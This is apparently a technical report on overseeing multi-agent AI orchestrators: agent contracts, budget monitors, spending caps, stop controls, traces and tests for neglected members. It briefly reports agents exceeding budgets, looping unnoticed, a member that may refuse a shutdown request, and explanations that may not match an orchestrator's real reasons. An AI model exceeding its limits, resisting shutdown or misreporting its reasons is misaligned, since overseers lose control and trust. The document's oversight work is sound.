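In a simple simulation with 80 clients, the system recovered in every tested case where always picking the best model had failed. Clients only had to learn when to try their second choice. After recovery, they mostly went back to picking the best model.

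Handwriting recognition was harder. Ten clients had ordinary images, and ten had images in which the digits 6 and 9 were upside down but kept their labels. In one run, clients that chose independently when to try the neglected model sent updates to both models in 798 of 800 rounds, but only one model was usable at the end. When suitable clients switched together and could stay with the neglected model for the whole run, 42 of 54 runs ended with two usable models. The independent clients had to stop after at most 160 updates in a row, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of switching together and staying longer.

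An agent that keeps notes or continues to train could face the same problem. If D gets one random task in a hundred, the group may learn how good D is now, but D may never get enough trade-journal work to become a specialist. A better trial would give D a run of trade-journal tasks before the orchestrator judges it.

### Fairness through debate

Adding promises or threats to an allocator's prompt made its division of work only somewhat more even. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) make the stronger claim that fairness can emerge when agents negotiate, though they studied fairness to patients rather than between the agents. In 600 debates, two language models proposed how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and operations among eight patients. One model consulted a text on an ethical theory, such as John Rawls's *A Theory of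 Justice*. The other had either no ethical guidance or orders to discriminate by race, age, sex and wealth. After three rounds, each model submitted a final allocation.

Chaki and colleagues write that the joint result can meet standards of fairness that neither agent would have reached alone. Their average scores can't confirm this because they cover each agent's final allocation separately and don't include a joint allocation or the agents' first proposals.

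The agent guided by Rawls's theory, which judges a division by how its worst-off member fares, made worse allocations when its partner was biased. It met an average of 67% of the worst-off patient's needs with a neutral partner and 59% with a biased one. The biased partner's own allocations met 6%. Without scores for the biased agent working alone, it is impossible to say how much the debate improved its allocations.

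Debate can also make an allocation worse. In one example, which the paper presents as a failure, the guided agent's first proposal met half of the worst-off patient's needs, and the final result met only a quarter. The agents had also promised 50 and 53 units of a medicine when only 45 were available. Chaki and colleagues attribute the limits of debate to Arrow's theorem, which states that no rule for combining individual rankings can satisfy several reasonable conditions at once. But the theorem doesn't explain why the agents promised more medicine than they had. An ordinary program could have rejected those totals, and it could also enforce a minimum for each patient.

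## Testing and overseeing an orchestrator's allocations

A program outside the orchestrator can enforce the orchestrator's budget. Wrongful neglect of a member is harder to detect, because an orchestrator can stay within every spending limit and still give a useful member nothing. An overseer therefore needs tests as well as limits and records.

### Contracts for agents

In late 2025, two agents in a four-agent research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran unnoticed for eleven days, until the engineers received a bill for $47,000. Ye and Tan (2026) use this case in *Agent Contracts* to argue that every agent should work under a contract that limits what it may consume. A contract has seven parts, which the table illustrates with invented terms for searcher D.

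| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Inputs | A question and a list of trade journals |
| O | Form and minimum quality of the output | Findings, each with a source |
| S | Skills and tools | Web search, but no payments |
| R | Resource limits | 18,000 tokens and 6 searches |
| T | Time limit | 10 minutes |
| Φ | Conditions for success | At least three journals checked |
| Ψ | Conditions for stopping | A limit reached, or a person cancels |

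Each success condition has a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract if the weights of the conditions it meets add up to a set threshold. Every active contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside. An overseer can see from the final state why each member stopped.

An orchestrator can divide its own contract into subcontracts. For every resource, a conservation law then applies:

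sum of what all the agents use ≤ total budget

The orchestrator must not promise its members more than its total budget. It can divide the budget equally, in proportion to each task's estimated difficulty, or according to the agents' requests. Ye and Tan suggest holding 10% to 15% in reserve and returning whatever a member leaves unused to a shared pool.

In the research group, the lead agent had 80,000 tokens left for four searchers. With a 10% reserve and equal shares, each searcher would get 18,000. If C finished after using 10,000, its unused 8,000 would join the 8,000 in reserve, and A could draw on that pool to reach 34,000, but not the 50,000 it used before. D would still have its full share when it started. This protection comes from the equal split, since the conservation law would also allow the lead agent to give D a budget of zero.

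Contracts also can't stop a single model call from using too many tokens, because the exact number is known only when the call ends. Agents sometimes exceed their budgets even when their prompt includes how much they have left. Ye and Tan therefore add a monitor outside the agent, which checks the total after each action and halts the agent if it has exceeded a limit.

### What the contracts achieved

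Ye and Tan's largest experiment used 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another testing it. Contracts limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, compared with no token limit and up to six rounds without a contract. Contracts cut average token use from 34,606 to 3,461 and reduced its variance about 525-fold. The pair solved 52.9% of the problems with contracts and 60.0% without. This difference of five problems was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss of that size.

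The token limit itself can't have caused the saving. If 70 runs average 3,461 tokens with a variance of 10.1 million, no run can have used more than about 30,000, so none reached the limit of 50,000. The saving probably came from the limits on rounds and calls, or from prompts that showed the agents their remaining budget.

In another experiment, three agents worked in sequence on 50 research topics. The orchestrator's budgets never exceeded the total, but a program can ensure this by adding them up in advance. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it, so an agent can exceed its budget even when the budgets add up correctly.

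In a third experiment, with 24 urgent messages to write, contracts that set limits reduced token use by 23% with no detectable loss of quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it.

The fourth experiment gave single agents 50 logic puzzles under three types of contract. The last column is calculated from the published percentages, assuming that runs that timed out counted as failures.

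| Contract | Time limit | Reasoning tokens | Correct | Timed out | Correct among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 30 s | 0 | 70% | 26% | 95% |
| Economical | 60 s | 718 | 76% | 14% | 88% |
| Balanced | 90 s | 1,519 | 86% | 10% | 96% |

Most of the difference between the urgent and balanced contracts seems to come from timeouts, because agents that finished did about as well under both. Ye and Tan instead present the results as a trade-off between quality and resources. The contracts changed the time limit and the reasoning effort together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

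### Spending caps and stop controls

Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all of them could limit steps and running time, but none offered a formal cost budget. By late 2026, some developers' tools offered one. The table covers the managed service described in Anthropic's *Session budgets*, Anthropic's development kit for building on Claude Code, the agent program described in Docker's *Budget*, and OpenAI's multi-agent interface for developers.

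| Tool | Limits | When the group reaches a limit | Record for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's managed service | Dollars per session | Agents pause until someone raises or removes the cap | Spending |
| Claude development kit | Dollars per query, agents at once, levels of nesting | The query stops, or the tool refuses a new agent | Transcript |
| Docker | Dollars, tokens or working time | The run ends | Spending |
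| OpenAI's interface | Agents at once, 6 by default | – | Work history |

These limits are all maximums, so none guarantees a member a minimum. Anthropic's managed service has no separate caps for individual agents, and a shared cap favours whichever agents use it first. Docker allows separate budgets, but the whole run ends when any of them runs out. If searcher A used up its own budget, D would still lose its chance to work.

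Docker gives agents that use the same named budget one shared total, because separate allowances would let a run multiply its spending by starting more subagents. Limits on each parent have a similar weakness. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* lists defaults of five active subagents per parent and five levels of nesting. Those two limits alone would allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents at once.

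Agents can also slightly exceed their caps. Anthropic's managed service checks spending before each model request, so every agent can finish a request it has already started. If 20 agents are each making a 10-cent request when a session reaches a $5 cap, the bill could approach $7. Docker's counters reset to zero if the server restarts, even when the old conversation resumes.

Claude Opus 5 starts subagents more readily than earlier models, so Anthropic offers developers a prompt to curb its delegation. Because a prompt only influences the model, Anthropic advises developers to set enforced limits as well.

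The controls for stopping one agent vary even within a company's products. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a person can open, message, interrupt or stop any member of a team, but the lead agent can only request a shutdown, which the member may refuse with an explanation. The web sidebar in OpenAI's ChatGPT shows what each subagent is doing but has no button to stop or redirect a single one. In Codex, users can ask the main agent to stop or redirect a subagent, but they then rely on the same agent whose allocations they may want to correct.

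### What the records contain

An orchestration trace should let an overseer reconstruct which agents received which resources. Zhang has published a standard format for traces that others can replay, with an example and a program that checks whether a file follows the format.

Commercial logs contain part of this information. Anthropic's Claude development kit can show a whole chain of delegation as one trace, with the number of tokens in each model request. Developers have to switch this on, and by default the trace leaves out the text that agents read and write. If the export fails, the agents keep running and the tool normally gives no warning, so an empty log can mean either that nothing happened or that the export failed.

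Anthropic warns that the kit's dollar amounts for spending are estimates. The `usage` field covers only the main agent, so an overseer who relied on it would miss everything the subagents spent. Another field includes the subagents' spending, but a crash can erase those figures.

OpenAI's interface logs when an agent creates, messages, waits for or interrupts a subagent. The log may omit the text of the messages, and a completed "create" event means only that the subagent started. The overseer would ideally have a record of which members the orchestrator considered for each task and the reasons for its choice, as well as a separate list of all the members.

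### Five tests for neglect

The following five tests are based on the known failures. Researchers have run related experiments, but the tests in this form are proposals. The numerical thresholds are examples that a developer would adjust according to how serious a mistake would be.

| Test | Measure | Pass condition | Related experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the budget | The first member to get nothing | Restoring its share doesn't improve results | MeterRouter at several budgets |
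| Swap labels | How much of the work moves with the label | Less than 10% of the original gap | DecisionBench with different information about peers |
| Improve a neglected member | Tasks until its share recovers | Recovery within 3,200 tasks, under the conditions below | Chiu and colleagues' market after one type of job rose in value |
| Add rare tasks | Success on those tasks | Within 5 points of the specialist working alone | LLMRank's best choice with hindsight |
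| Replay decisions | Success with another member forced in | No better on average than the original choice | One method in Zhang's collection, for single messages |

In the budget test, a developer runs the same tasks with 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the usual budget and records every member's share. When a member first gets nothing, the developer restores its previous share, cuts the other shares to keep the total the same, and repeats the run. If the results improve, the orchestrator dropped the wrong member. The best split of a small budget can leave the weakest agent with nothing, so dropping a member isn't a failure in itself. MeterRouter's average team sizes don't show whether it dropped the right agents. The developer should also shrink only one resource at a time, to avoid the confusion between time and reasoning in Ye and Tan's puzzles.

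The label test checks for profile bias. The developer swaps the descriptions of two members but leaves their models, tools and records unchanged. Suppose B gets 50% of the tasks and D gets 10%. The influence of the label is

(D's new share − D's old share) / (B's old share − D's old share)

If D's share rises to 40% after the swap, the result is 30/40, or 75%. A result near zero means the work still follows the members' records. An orchestrator with no records can reasonably rely on descriptions, so each member should complete perhaps 50 tasks before the swap. DecisionBench changed what orchestrators knew about their peers, but didn't swap the peers' descriptions.

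To test recovery, the developer gives a neglected member a better model without changing its name or description, then counts the tasks until that member receives at least half the share it would get in a fresh run with the better model. An orchestrator whose weights no longer change can pass only if it reads recent results. Chiu and colleagues' experiment tested a different kind of adjustment, because a type of job in their market became more valuable but no agent secretly became more capable.

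The test set should include tasks for specialists. To find them, the developer runs every member on a collection of unusual tasks and keeps those that only one member can do reliably. The tasks should be recognisable, and the developer has to score them separately because they barely affect the overall success rate. If a set of 400 tasks includes 20 of this kind and the specialist receives none of them, its long-run share of such tasks is probably below 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

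Ordinary traces don't show what would have happened if the orchestrator had chosen differently. Replays test this by rerunning a task from one decision onward with D in place of B. B has to run again too, because if the developer picked only failed runs and compared D's new result with B's old one, D would get a second chance that B didn't.

About 64 runs with each member would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Running each member once at 64 different decisions would show whether the orchestrator underuses D in general, while doing all the runs at one decision would show only whether that choice was wrong. A fair replay must give both members the same files and web results, so a log of events isn't enough to set one up.

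### How many tasks the recovery test needs

Suppose a group has ten members and assigns 5% of its tasks at random. Each member then gets 0.5% of the tasks this way, or one trial per 200 tasks. D used to succeed 40% of the time, and its new model succeeds 70% of the time. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of trials needed to detect the improvement is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

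The figure 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test. The figure 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For D, the calculation is

n = [(0.806 + 0.386) / 0.3]² = 15.8

D therefore needs 16 trials, which take 3,200 tasks. Smaller improvements take much longer to detect.

| D's new success rate | Trials | Tasks for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 1,800 |
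| 70% | 16 | 3,200 |
| 60% | 38 | 7,600 |
| 50% | 151 | 30,200 |

The formula is an approximation that slightly underestimates the number of trials needed when there are so few. If the orchestrator requires 10 successes in 16 trials, the chance of a false alarm is 5.8%. An exact test that keeps this below 5% and has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect requires 12 successes in 19 trials, or 3,800 tasks.

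The calculation also treats D's old success rate as known. If the orchestrator has to estimate that rate from the same number of trials, it needs about 33 before the change and 33 after, so detection takes 6,600 tasks from the moment D improves. This figure is more realistic because a neglected member is unlikely to have a long record.

Sending all the random tasks to D would reduce the number needed from 3,200 to 320, but it would leave the other members without trials. In normal operation, the orchestrator also doesn't know which member has improved. If it tests all ten at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. It could respond to a promising result by giving that member a few more trials before changing its regular share. Because this lets it react before the evidence is conclusive, a good orchestrator could recover sooner than estimated here.

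### Influence and stated reasons

Even a complete count of the orchestrator's calls can misidentify the neglected member. INFORM found experts that the orchestrator rarely called but that strongly influenced its choices, and the lazy executor in ReMA took every turn while contributing almost nothing. A developer can test a member's contribution by hiding its reports and rerunning the rest of the task. If the answers stay equally good, the member was redundant for those tasks.

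An orchestrator's explanation of why it chose a member may not describe what caused the choice. Suppose it picks B and cites B's past success. If the developer swaps only B's and D's descriptions, and the orchestrator then picks D and again cites past success, the description was at least part of the cause. The explanation can still give the developer something to test, but it shouldn't count as proof that the orchestrator treated the members properly.

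### Watching many agents at once

Reading the traces directly is practical only for small groups. A 20,000-token transcript contains about 15,000 words and takes roughly an hour to read, so 20 subagents' transcripts of that length would take about 20 hours. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls manually searching long traces for the responsible agent and the decisive step "inefficient and unscalable".

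Live supervision is no easier. According to OpenAI, a subagent's request for approval in Codex can appear while the user is looking at the main conversation. The request shows which subagent sent it, and the user can open that subagent's work before answering. With many subagents, checking the work every time leaves the user little attention for how the group divides its budget, but without checking, they may approve actions they don't understand.

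Interfaces can also hide the members that an overseer should check for neglect. When more than three members of a team are idle, Claude Code collapses the extra ones into a single row, while failed and working members keep their own rows. This makes the screen easier to read, but a member that has had no work all day can be less visible than a busy one.

A program can watch for neglect more reliably than a person can. If D should handle one task in 20, the chance that 60 consecutive tasks don't need it is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. An alarm after 60 tasks without a call to D would give an overseer a reason to replay a few decisions and force the orchestrator to use D. For a specialist needed once in 200 tasks, the same standard would require waiting about 600 tasks, so a rare-task test would usually find the problem sooner.
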